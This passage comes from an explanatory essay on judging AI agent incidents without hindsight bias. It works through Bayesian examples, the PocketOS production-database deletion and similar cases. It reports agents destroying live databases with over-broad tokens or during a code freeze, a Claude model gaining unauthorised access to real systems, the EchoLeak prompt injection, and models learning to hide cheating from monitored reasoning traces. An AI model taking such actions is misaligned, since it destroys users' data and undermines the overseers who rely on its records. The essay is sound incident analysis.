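Giving everyone the same passage deals with Hedden's point about missing evidence, but not fully with the point about misreading, because students may have been unsure what the passage supported. For example, the estimated chance of a British victory over the Gurkhas rose from about 34% to 57%. A student who thought 6% and 62% were equally good readings of the passage would have answered 34%. On learning that the British had won, this student should favour the 62% reading by about ten to one, which gives a new answer of 57%. The whole shift could therefore be rational, but only for someone extremely unsure how to read 150 words. Even this student should have gone back to 34% when asked to ignore the ending, whereas Fischhoff's students generally stayed too high.

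Neither of Hedden's points explains the outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's roulette gambles. Sanchirico suspects that students imagined extra knowledge in the medical stories, but seems to accept that the gambles ruled this out. The remaining worry is that some students called a choice "bad" simply because it turned out badly.

Gerken's defence is weaker for some studies of mock jurors. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city drawbridge that could trap debris and flood the properties upstream. Wittlin reports that 24% of those judging beforehand thought the city should take a precaution, while 57% of those who knew about a flood thought it should have taken one. Sanchirico points out that the city had operated the bridge for months. Jurors could reasonably suppose that the city knew more about the danger than they had read, and the study can't separate that inference from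 bias.

People may also take "how likely was it?" as a request for their best current estimate. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people's average estimate fell from 59% under hindsight instructions to 49% when they then received foresight instructions.

Gerken is probably right that the central experiments found a real error, though repeat studies disagree about its size. Hedden and Sanchirico are right about many ordinary cases, in which the judge knows less than the people involved did. Outside analysts of agent incidents are in that position and are also prone to the error, so it helps to calculate how much evidence an outcome provides about a decision.

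### A worked example

Suppose that 20% of agent deployments are careless, meaning that the firm skipped precautions a competent one would take. Careless deployments fail 10% of the time and careful ones fail 2% of the time. (These figures are invented.) An analyst hears that a deployment has failed and knows nothing else about it.

Out of 1,000 deployments, 200 are careless and 800 are careful. The careless ones produce 20 failures and the careful ones 16, so 20 of the 36 failures, or about 56%, come from careless deployments. Learning that a deployment failed raises the probability that it was careless from 20% to about 56%.

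The same calculation is quicker with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. A failure is five times as probable if the deployment was careless (10% against 2%), so the ratio is 5. The odds of carelessness before the failure were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by the ratio gives odds of 5 to 4, so the probability of carelessness after the failure is 5 out of 9, or about 56%.

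The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. In Wittlin's example, half of all decisions are bad, and bad decisions turn out badly 75% of the time, compared with 25% for good ones. The ratio is only 3, but a bad outcome raises the probability of a bad decision from 50% to 75% because bad decisions were already so common.

In practice an analyst will seldom know the ratio, and the answer is sensitive to it:

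| Likelihood ratio | Odds of carelessness after a failure | Probability of carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 5 to 4 | 56% |
| 10 | 10 to 4 | 71% |

Hindsight bias can inflate the ratio between how often careless and careful deployments lead to such an outcome. Just after a deletion, people can easily believe that careless deployments usually end this way and careful ones almost never do. A figure from past records is safer. If there are no records, an estimate from someone who has not heard about the incident is the next best option.

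In this example, success is much weaker evidence than failure. Of the 964 deployments that succeed, 180 are careless, so a success lowers the probability of carelessness only from 20% to just under 19%. One clean run is therefore almost no evidence that the settings were careful, though a year without trouble would be better evidence.

Even a correct calculation can do harm if people use it to justify punishment. Pelled (2023), in *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, argues that courts should usually disregard outcomes even if they weigh them rationally, because using them skews the court's view of what people did and distorts the incentive to follow the rules. One exception is for outcomes that could count either for or against the defendant. Public commentary on agents rarely meets that condition, since it starts from failures. In the example, 16 careful deployments come under suspicion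 because they failed, while 180 careless ones attract no attention. A 56% probability of carelessness is a good reason to investigate a firm's precautions, but it doesn't justify announcing that the firm took none.

### When the outcome adds nothing

The 56% applies only when all the analyst knows is that the deployment failed. Suppose the activity log and the settings show that the firm took every precaution on a sensible list, and the analyst now puts the probability of carelessness at 1%. Even if the failure multiplied those 1-to-99 odds by five, the probability would still be below 5%. The true multiple would be smaller, since careless deployments fail more often mainly because they lack those precautions, and this one had them. If the record settles whether the firm was careless, the failure adds no further evidence. Wittlin compares this to a witness's testimony that the red car ran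 the stop sign, which has little value once there is a video of the accident.

An outcome also can't show whether a known risk was worth taking. Wittlin imagines a father who manages his children's savings and bets half the money on black at roulette. His chance of losing is 52.6%. Whether a prudent person would accept that chance is a matter of judgement, and the answer is the same whether he wins or loses. Similarly, if everyone agrees that the cottage firm's engineer ran a risk of 1 in 500, the deletion has no bearing on whether that risk was acceptable.

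The severity of the harm often isn't evidence of a bad decision either. Suppose two firms make the same decisions and their agents make the same mistaken deletion. That week, the hosting platform was testing nightly backups on randomly chosen customers without telling anyone. One firm was in the trial and recovers everything, while the other permanently loses 40,000 records. A careless firm was as likely to be in the trial as a careful one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of carelessness don't change. The permanent loss may matter for compensation, but it should not lower anyone's rating of the decision.

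If firms instead arranged their own backups, careful firms would be more likely to have them, so a permanent loss would be evidence of carelessness until the analyst found out directly whether the firm had backups. Wittlin gives the example of advisers whose clients had each asked for a safe investment. A loss of 2% means little, because competent advisers often have small losses, but a loss of 99% suggests something worse than bad luck, possibly fraud.

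The type of harm can be better evidence of a bad decision than its severity. A surgical sponge left inside a patient is stronger evidence of malpractice than a fatal heart attack after surgery, although the death is worse. Careful surgical teams almost never leave sponges behind, but their patients do sometimes have heart attacks.

Analysts who have decided that severity is irrelevant in a case should also check that knowing the outcome has not changed their estimate of the risk. In ten experiments with 2,043 people, *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń) found that people thought harm had been more probable when it occurred than when the outcome was neutral, and as a result put more blame on the person who acted.

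### A test for using an outcome

Before counting an outcome against anyone, an analyst can ask what the outcome shows that the record does not. A good answer is a fact about the situation before the harm. The record must not already settle that fact, and the outcome must be more probable if the fact is true than if it is false. "It shows how reckless they were" is not a good answer because it doesn't identify any such fact.

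Judges on a US appeals court disagreed about a case of this kind in *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988). A police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat, and said the movement looked like someone going for a weapon. The driver turned out to be unarmed. The majority held that this was irrelevant because the officer could not have known it. The dissenting judges thought it could help a jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. Other witnesses disputed the officer's description, so the record did not settle how the driver had moved, and an unarmed man is less likely to move as if drawing a gun. With a clear video, the jury would have had much less need to infer the movement from the fact that he was unarmed.

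The test also gives a company that holds the logs a reason to publish them. Wittlin observes that a willingness to consider outcomes may "smoke out" better evidence, since a party with a good explanation will want to produce it. Analysts should expect this only of a party that has the evidence. The cottage firm cannot publish the developer's test results, so analysts should infer nothing from its silence about them.

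In the cottage firm's case, the activity log shows that the agent looked for another key and that the key opened the live database, so the analyst doesn't need the deletion to establish either fact. The log does not show whether the developer had seen this behaviour in testing. The deletion makes it somewhat more likely that the developer had, which is enough to justify asking for its test results.

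## Establishing what the agent did before asking who is at fault

The cottage firm's analyst should begin with a timeline that gives the time and supporting record for each event. The analyst should start it well before the deletion, perhaps on the day someone saved the live key in the project folder, and work forwards. In hindsight, people tend to think the danger became visible earlier than it did, and timestamps limit that mistake.

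Some timeline entries will have stronger evidence than others. The hosting platform's server log can support "At 10:42 the agent sent a delete command with the live key." "The agent mistook the database for the test copy" is an inference from the reasoning trace. "The agent ignored the warning signs" is a judgement and should stay out of the timeline. An analyst who labels each entry as a logged fact or an inference can correct the inferences later without redoing the rest.

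### Which records can test which causes

The framework of Ezell and colleagues helps an analyst decide which records to ask for. It groups causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Each group is a set of hypotheses, and the analyst needs different records to test different hypotheses.

System factors, from the training data to the system prompt, stay the same from one job to the next. Some are hard to identify, even for the developer. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause it. A system prompt is easier to check. When xAI's chatbot Grok began raising an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the company traced this to an edit to its system prompt.

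Contextual factors are specific to the task the agent was doing. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer support agent that looks up each caller's order history through an online service. The service limits how often the agent can query it, so at busy times the agent falls back on generic advice. An investigator who examined only the model would miss the cause.

Cognitive errors come in four types, which follow the order in which an agent works. In the cottage firm's case they would look like this:

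- Observation: the database's name was in the agent's input, and nothing in its output took account of it.
- Understanding: the agent read the name and concluded that this was the test copy under a new name.
- Decision-making: the agent wrote that the database might be live and deleted the records anyway.
- Action execution: the agent set out to delete only old records but wrote a command that deleted all of them.

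The invented reasoning trace, which includes the word "probably", points to the second category and partly to the third. Categories can overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever one helps them find a fix.

The table follows their list of records, with the cottage firm as the example.

| Record | Causes it can test | What it could show about the cottage firm |
|---|---|---|
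| User's prompt | Contextual | Whether the engineer named a database |
| Files, web pages and other outside information | Contextual | Whether the configuration file labelled the key as live |
| System prompt | System | Whether the agent had standing instructions to ask before deleting |
| Scaffolding logs | System | Whether any filter checked the command |
| Reasoning trace | All three | Whether the agent wrote anything about a live database |
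| Model's responses and actions, with timestamps | All three | Which commands the agent sent, and in what order |
| System documents and change logs | System | Whether a recent update changed how the model handles failed logins |
| Tool records | Contextual | What the key could do, and the state of the database before and after |

These records are usually split among several parties. In this case, the coding platform would hold the prompts and scaffolding logs, the developer the training documents, the hosting platform the record of the deletion, and the firm its own permission settings.

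Testing some hypotheses requires rerunning the incident. An investigator needs the same model version, scaffolding and settings, including those that control randomness. Because a model's output varies, one rerun that ends safely proves little. Comparing a hundred reruns with the stray key in the folder to a hundred without it would provide much stronger evidence.

Investigators may even need to check which model was running. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an Anthropic safety system had switched the session to another model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion. An investigator who assumed the developer's original choice was still running would have tested the wrong model.

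### How long records last and who can see them

The analyst should ask for records quickly. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored by default. Such terms change, so the analyst needs the rule that applied to that type of account on the day of the incident. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep data for five years from consumers who let it train on their conversations. If a firm discovers a deletion six weeks after it happened, the developer's copy of the log may be gone, and the only remaining copy may be on the engineer's own machine.

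Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, and keep them longer when an investigation needs them. They suggest longer periods for agents that handle riskier work, such as financial decisions or purchases. Reviewing stored records can also reveal incidents nobody had noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of old test transcripts that found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to organisations' real systems.

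Outsiders rarely see an agent's prompts or logs, because public incident databases draw on news articles and voluntary reports that seldom include them. Developers have the logs but little incentive to publish what they find, and the logs may contain users' private information. As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators the full versions on request.

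Public information about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that Copilot's scaffolding stopped neither the malicious email nor the harmful output, but it does not show why the model complied. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. Labelling outside text more clearly might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

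To tell the two apart, investigators would need the email as the agent received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. They would also need Microsoft's change logs to judge whether its fix was adequate. Without these, an outsider knows that Microsoft fixed the reported flaw but cannot measure the remaining risk.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS was using the agent through Cursor, a coding platform made by Anysphere. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway was the hosting platform.

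Two first-hand accounts are public. Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave the founder's version while the data was still missing. Railway's version came from Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the recovery. Together with some press reports, they give this timeline:

- **Before the incident.** PocketOS creates a Railway token, a key that lets software act on an account, in order to add and remove web domains. It stores the token in a file.
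- **Friday 24 April, afternoon.** The agent is doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, and runs into a mismatch in its login details. It finds the token in an unrelated file and sends Railway a command to delete a storage volume. Railway carries out the command at once. The volume holds the live database.
- **Within ten minutes.** Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on the social network X.
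- **Some time before Crane's post.** Crane asks the agent why it did this, and the agent writes what Crane calls a confession.
- **Saturday 25 April.** Customers arrive to collect cars for which the rental firms have no bookings. PocketOS restores a three-month-old backup, and Crane helps its clients rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still cannot say whether it can recover the data.
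- **Sunday 26 April, evening.** Cooper restores the data within an hour from Railway's disaster backups, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*.
- **Afterwards.** Railway changes its system so that deletions sent this way take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did on its dashboard.

The evidence is strongest for the command itself. Crane and Abdelwahab published the same text, and Abdelwahab confirmed that Railway had accepted it with a valid token. Nobody disputes that an agent sent it, but the evidence for that probably comes from PocketOS's side, because Railway's system treated the request just as it would have treated one from an ordinary script.

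The agent's reason is much less certain. Crane wrote that the agent deleted the volume "entirely on its own initiative" to fix the login problem. Abdelwahab wrote something similar, but Railway presumably could not see the agent's session, so his account probably repeats Crane's explanation and is not independent evidence. Crane's post includes neither the prompt nor the reasoning trace, so readers cannot check what the agent had been asked to do or what it wrote before it acted.

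| Claim | Made by | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The command deleted the live volume | Crane and Abdelwahab | A record: the command, which both published |
| The token's powers went far beyond web domains | Crane and Abdelwahab | A record: Railway accepted the token for a deletion |
| Railway offered no narrower tokens | Crane; Abdelwahab disagrees | Railway's documentation at the time could settle it |
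| The recent backups were gone | Crane | Railway's documentation and what PocketOS could recover that weekend |
| The customer got all its data back | Abdelwahab; The Deep Dive disagrees | A company's statement, which PocketOS could confirm |
| The agent was trying to fix the login problem | Crane and Abdelwahab | Inference, at least partly from the agent's later reply |

The two sides disagree less about the token than they seem to. Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. None of those limits restricts a token to one kind of operation, such as changing web domains, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able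 to delete the site's data.

Accounts of the backups differ partly because they were written at different times. When Crane wrote that the recent backups were gone, his claim matched the warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab later explained that the command had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway kept separate copies elsewhere. The Deep Dive reported the recovery and a remaining three-month gap in the data. The report of a gap may come from Crane's earlier post, though only PocketOS could confirm this.

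In his post, Crane quoted Cooper's reply to his alert ("That 1000% shouldn't be possible") but later complained that Cooper had not responded publicly. Both could be true if the reply was private. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that a Railway employee attributed much of the delay to a support engineer who thought a colleague was already handling the request.

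Secondary accounts added their own mistakes. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor. This treats the model's developer and the coding platform as one company, so a reader would blame Anthropic for any fault in Cursor's scaffolding. Random Chaos' *AI coding agent wipes production database, posts unprompted confession* wrongly described the confession as unprompted, since Crane had asked for it.

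Mallett also put the outage at 30 hours, as did the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The number probably comes from Crane's count of the hours he had waited for Railway to answer. By then PocketOS's customers were working again from the old backup, and full recovery was still a day away, so 30 hours is the length of neither the outage nor the recovery. The OECD's summary, which an AI system wrote, also attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, although nobody has published the task's wording.

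Structured databases can make this kind of guess look like a finding. In the AI Incident Database, an automatic classification of *Incident 1469* lists "AI" in the field for the main cause. But the database defines that field as the party *presented* as the main cause, so an analyst who counted such entries would be measuring how often coverage blames AI rather than how often AI is the cause.

Two of the companies are missing from the timeline. The Deep Dive reported that neither Anthropic nor Cursor had made a public statement, and they are the likeliest holders of the system prompt, the scaffolding logs and the reasoning trace. (Crane also listed earlier complaints about Cursor, which matter for what PocketOS could have foreseen.)

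### What an agent's apology is worth as evidence

Much of the coverage treated the agent's reply as the explanation for the deletion. Crane called it "the agent on the record, in writing". The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* rejected that view. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warned that some details came from the chatbot itself.

The sceptics have the better argument. A language model writes each reply from the text it has been given. By the time Crane asked his question, that text would normally have included the command, its result and the rules the agent was meant to follow. An apology listing the broken rules is a likely reply to such a question, whatever led the agent to run the command. The agent would probably be about as likely to write "I guessed" if it had not guessed as if it had, so the statement is very weak evidence that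 it guessed.

An analyst with access to the model could test whether its confession adds anything to the log. The analyst would give a fresh session the log of a deletion that another system carried out, present it as the model's own work, and ask why it deleted the data. If the model produces an equally fluent confession, the original confession contains nothing that was not already in the log.

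The reply is still useful as a list of things to check:

- The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything. The user's prompts would settle that.
- It wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation. The log would show whether it had opened those pages.
- It quoted a rule against destructive git commands, git being a program that tracks versions of code. Crane confirmed that the rules it cited were consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and PocketOS's own. But the deletion was not a git command, so the agent broke the spirit of the quoted rule and not its wording.
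- It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is a statement about its earlier reasoning, and only text from before the deletion could support it.

The agent's statement that it had violated "every principle" it was given is a judgment that no record can confirm, and the git rule suggests it is exaggerated.

In July 2026 another agent took the blame, this time apparently before anyone had asked. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. According to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), the agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database for this, which it empties and rebuilds, but the agent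 gave it the address of the live database.

Prisma reset all 22 tables. The site lost its users, its reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools, and two tables vanished because the outdated files Prisma worked from did not include them. The agent then wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and soon afterwards that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*. That record dates the incident to 28 July, while one of the reports it lists says early August. The later date must be wrong, because Antipov's article appeared on 30 July.

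The mechanism is clearer in this case than in PocketOS, and the apology does not help explain it. The command and Prisma's normal behaviour explain how the data disappeared, but not which mistake led to the command. Antipov wrote that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one, but it might have known the database was live and overlooked that Prisma empties any database it is given as a shadow. A warning label on the live database might prevent the first mistake but not the second. The apology, "I am to blame", fits either mistake and leaves out the developer's decision to give the agent access to the live database.

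An unprompted apology is somewhat better evidence than PocketOS's, which answered an accusing question, but the agent still wrote it knowing the outcome. The apology was also useful because the developer learned about the damage from it straight away.

Other agents have explained themselves in more human terms. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze that should have prevented any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that, when questioned, the agent admitted to panicking in response to empty queries. A log can show that the queries came back empty and that the agent then ran forbidden commands, but not that it panicked. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent began its apology with "You're right to be angry" and blamed the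 loss on its "own carelessness", but it didn't identify any step in its work that anyone could check.

Sometimes the only explanation available is the agent's own. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user of a Gemini-based agent describes finding a database empty after stopping a command. The agent said it had accidentally deleted everything while trying to reset an administrator's password. That may be true, but the database's log would be much better evidence.

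### Whether reasoning traces are better evidence

A reasoning trace has a clear advantage over an apology because the model writes it before the damage, so neither the outcome nor an angry question can have shaped it. The trace may still leave out what drove the action.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and justified the choice in their written reasoning without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's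 R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and the figures for current ones may be quite different.

Training can make traces less informative. Ezell and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in which a model's trace contained an explicit plan to cheat on a coding test. When the researchers strongly penalised such text, models could learn to hide the misbehaviour.

The presence of an incriminating line in a trace is therefore better evidence than its absence. If the cottage firm's agent wrote "this may be the live database" and then deleted it, the analyst has good grounds to look for a fault in decision-making. But a trace that never mentions a live database doesn't show that nothing in the agent's input pointed to one. If the agent is rerun with only a clearer name for the database and stops deleting records, the name mattered, whatever the trace contains.

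### Automated tools for finding the failure

Investigators can ask another language model to find the mistake in a long log, but models did this poorly in the main early test, the Who and When benchmark. Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time.

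The models in that test are far behind today's, so current tools probably do better. A more lasting problem is that the benchmark attributes each failure to one agent and one decisive step. The model, the developer, two platforms and the user all contributed to the cottage firm's deletion, so a tool could find the exact command that destroyed the records and still miss what made that command possible.

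When a model reads a complete log, the outcome may also bias its judgment of the earlier steps. An analyst can check for this with the design psychologists use on people. One session of the model gets the log up to just before the deletion, another gets the same log with the deletion, and a third gets it with a harmless ending. All three rate the same earlier decision. If the ratings differ by more than the ordinary variation between sessions, the ending has influenced them.

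It is easier to get ratings that aren't influenced by the outcome from a model than from a human reviewer who already knows the outcome and cannot forget it. The analyst can use ratings from model sessions that were never shown the outcome. This method is less reliable for a famous case, because the model's training data may include accounts of the incident.

### How much an outsider can find out

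Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about incidents, thinks that outsiders can hardly investigate a large public incident well. The PocketOS incident is considerable evidence for his view, because outsiders don't have the prompt, the trace or the approval settings, and they don't know what an ordinary working day with the agent looked like.

The best reply is that insiders also see only part of an incident, and outsiders can compare their accounts. On the Saturday, Crane knew far more about his own systems than any reader did, but he was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Railway knew about its backups but probably could not see the agent's session. A week later, a careful reader of both posts could correct Crane about the backups and see that Railway's explanation of the agent's motive added little to Crane's.

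Public attention can also lead to the release of records. TechRepublic reports that Railway's employee said the company resolved the problem after Crane contacted Cooper on X, and Railway's own account followed the public argument. If readers had waited for an internal investigation, they would have depended on companies that have reasons to withhold some findings.

Hochstein's objection is strongest against outsiders who try to explain everything. From the published evidence, an outsider can say that the agent used a token with excessive permissions to delete a live volume, and that Railway's system did not delay the command, but it is still unknown why the agent sent it.

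## Reconstructing what could have been foreseen

After establishing what the agent did, the analyst asks what people could have expected it to do. Each decision in the timeline needs its own answer, because the people involved knew different things at the time. The cottage firm's engineer switched off approvals after a dozen jobs without problems, while the developer had chosen the agent's training rewards months earlier, without having heard of the firm.

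### Why an action made sense at the time

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods argue that an investigator must find out why an action made sense to the person who took it. Few people set out to cause an accident, so if an action looks senseless, the investigator has probably not yet learned what the person could see, what they were trying to do and what else was taking their attention. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, Dekker treats "How could they not have noticed?" as a reaction to failure. Failure surprises people, and blaming someone's error quickly relieves that surprise.

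If the cottage firm's engineer had confirmed 200 harmless commands that week, switching approvals off would look like an ordinary response to a tiresome confirmation screen. The analyst would then have evidence that the screen appeared too often.

Showing that a decision made sense at the time does not excuse it, though. Reading a text message after an hour on an empty road also makes sense to the driver who does it. To judge a decision, the analyst still needs the standard of foreseeability. Dekker and Woods's principle helps in applying that standard because it requires the analyst to find out what information was available and how it looked then.

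The principle is about people, and the nearest equivalent for the model is the text it had been given when it produced the command. The activity log should contain that text.

### A flood, judged before and after

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, the drawbridge study that Wittlin cites, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how well people apply this standard once they know the outcome. Seventy-six Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new bridge in Duluth. The city had to decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when no boats passed, to raise the bridge if ice or debris dammed the river. An operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. The precaution was worth its cost if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%, and the students were told to use that threshold.

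One group heard a planning meeting held before the decision, and the others heard a trial. In the trial version, the city had hired nobody, and the river had flooded a bakery after a barge and some ice lodged under the bridge. Actors read almost the same testimony in both versions.

At the planning meeting, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted the operator. At the trial, 15 of 26 (58%) held the city liable for not hiring one. Another 25 students heard the trial with an added warning from the judge about hindsight, and 14 of them (56%) held the city liable.

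The testimony could support either answer. The river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. A retired dock inspector recalled boats breaking loose four or five times in 40 years. Each had roughly a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If they were independent, both would happen in the same year about once a century. But a sudden thaw could cause both, and ice could dam the river without a boat. A student who had just heard how a thaw, a barge and the ice combined would find it hard to treat them as separate risks.

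The gap between the planning meeting and the two trial groups is 33 percentage points, but with so few students the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54. The study has other weaknesses. People may think differently in a meeting about spending money than in a trial about blame. The recording did not tell jurors that the bakery had to prove its case, which may have made them more willing to find against the city. Students who held the city liable put the chance of a flood at 17.8% on average, close to the 15.9% given by those who had wanted an operator at the meeting. Some may have reached a verdict first and then picked a number on the side of 10% that supported it. Sanchirico's objection about what the city may have known also stands.

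Even so, three-quarters of one group made a choice that most of the other groups called negligent. A firm that takes reasonable care can't count on people judging that care reasonable after an accident.

### Whether judges do better

Judges have training and practice in setting information aside, but the evidence on whether this helps them judge what was foreseeable is mixed. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case, telling only some of them the outcome. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, those who knew the outcome thought it more foreseeable and were therefore more likely to find negligence. The judges were fairly new to the job, with one to eight years of trial experience.

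Oeberst and Goeckenjan also asked how foreseeable some kind of harm was. The two groups of judges did not differ significantly on this question. This may only mean that the judges who weren't told the outcome had to guess what "harm" referred to. It could also mean that hindsight mostly inflates how foreseeable the particular chain of events seems. An analyst can allow for both possibilities by asking separately how foreseeable this harm was and how foreseeable any serious harm was.

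A much larger project found the same bias among people who investigate failed companies. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies with a total of 1,729 legal professionals. Those who knew that a company had gone bankrupt thought the bankruptcy more foreseeable and judged the director's actions more harshly. Both effects were stronger among people who believed in free will. Strohmaier and colleagues had expected this because such people tend to favor punishment more, and wanting to blame a director gives them a reason to see the bankruptcy as foreseeable.

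The main evidence on the other side is *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011), which asked 900 American judges whether the police had sufficient grounds for a search. Judges who knew what the search had found ruled much as the others did, even though hindsight changed their estimates of what a search was likely to find. So a biased estimate does not have to produce a biased ruling. One plausible reason is that search law has detailed rules about what counts as sufficient grounds, so judges don't have to rely only on their sense of the odds. An analyst of an agent incident could similarly list the precautions a competent firm takes, and only then look at which ones this firm took.

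Judges do less well at disregarding facts that they are legally required to ignore. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) describes a hypothetical sexual assault trial in which 49% of judges convicted the defendant. Other judges also read testimony about the complainant's sexual history. Most of them ruled it inadmissible, but only 20% convicted. In another study, judges in a product liability case took account of safety improvements made after the accident, although they had been told this evidence was inadmissible.

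Analysts of agent incidents often face that last problem, since companies announce fixes within days. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, introduced after PocketOS lost its data, shows that a delay was technically possible, but not that a competent hosting company would have thought one necessary in April.

### What reduces the bias

Asking people to ignore the outcome has little or no effect, as Fischhoff found with his students in 1975. Gordon (2014) reviewed the remedies in a master's thesis, *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, and concluded that several others also have little or no effect: explaining the bias to people, paying them for accuracy, telling them they will have to answer for their judgement, giving them feedback and another try, and having them decide as a group.

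The judge in the flood study went further than telling jurors to ignore the outcome, and asked them to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently. The share who held the city liable was less than two percentage points lower with the warning than without it. But the study is too small to show that the warning was useless, because the result is compatible with a true reduction of almost 30 points or an increase of about 25.

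People show less hindsight bias when they have to produce arguments for other outcomes themselves. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and others, physicians learned which diagnosis had proved correct, and some then had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true. Those physicians showed less hindsight bias than the rest, though still some. Roese and Vohs call this method "consider the opposite" and describe it as consistently effective in fields from auditing to political analysis, but they give no average figure for how much it helps. They also advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a tenth tend to conclude that the real outcome was inevitable.

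There are exceptions. Gordon cites a 1997 study in which the method had no effect on professional judges evaluating auditors. JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight*, an article for trial lawyers, reports research by Conklin (2022) in which a prompt given before the evidence significantly reduced the bias. Timing can't be the whole explanation, since the judge in the flood study also gave part of the warning before the evidence.

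Roese and Vohs point out that imagining a different outcome can strengthen hindsight bias if it draws attention to one satisfying cause. For example, thinking "If the engineer had only checked the key, the records would be safe" makes the deletion look more predictable. A better exercise is to explain how the same job could have ended harmlessly even if nobody had been more careful. The password might have lasted another week, or the stray key might have belonged to a second test copy.

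Hiding the outcome from a reviewer is the only method that removes the bias completely, since people can't be influenced by something they don't know. In the flood study, that bias was the 33-point difference between the planning meeting and the trials. But courts can hardly conceal from a jury that an accident has happened. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest using the method for expert witnesses instead, so that a doctor asked about possible malpractice would see only what the accused doctor had seen. They concede that this would fail in a famous case.

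Gordon describes a use of the method in the Israeli army. Intelligence cadets receive reports much like those available before the surprise attack of October 1973, with details changed to disguise their origin, and estimate the chance of war. Year after year they fail to predict war, although Israelis commonly regard the 1973 war as a gross intelligence failure. This evidence is anecdotal, since Gordon heard about the exercise from former intelligence officers and gives no figures. The exercise also doesn't establish whether the attack was foreseeable, because experienced officers who had followed Egypt for years might have read the same reports differently.

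Recording predictions in advance lets people correct false memories of what they expected. Someone who wrote down "5% chance of data loss" can check the record if they later remember saying 30%. But writing it down may not stop them from feeling that the loss was bound to happen, and the survey of conference posters found almost no link between registering predictions and being surprised by results. The better reason to record predictions is to give the analyst an estimate that the outcome cannot have influenced. Few firms record predictions, so analysts usually have to create a substitute afterwards.

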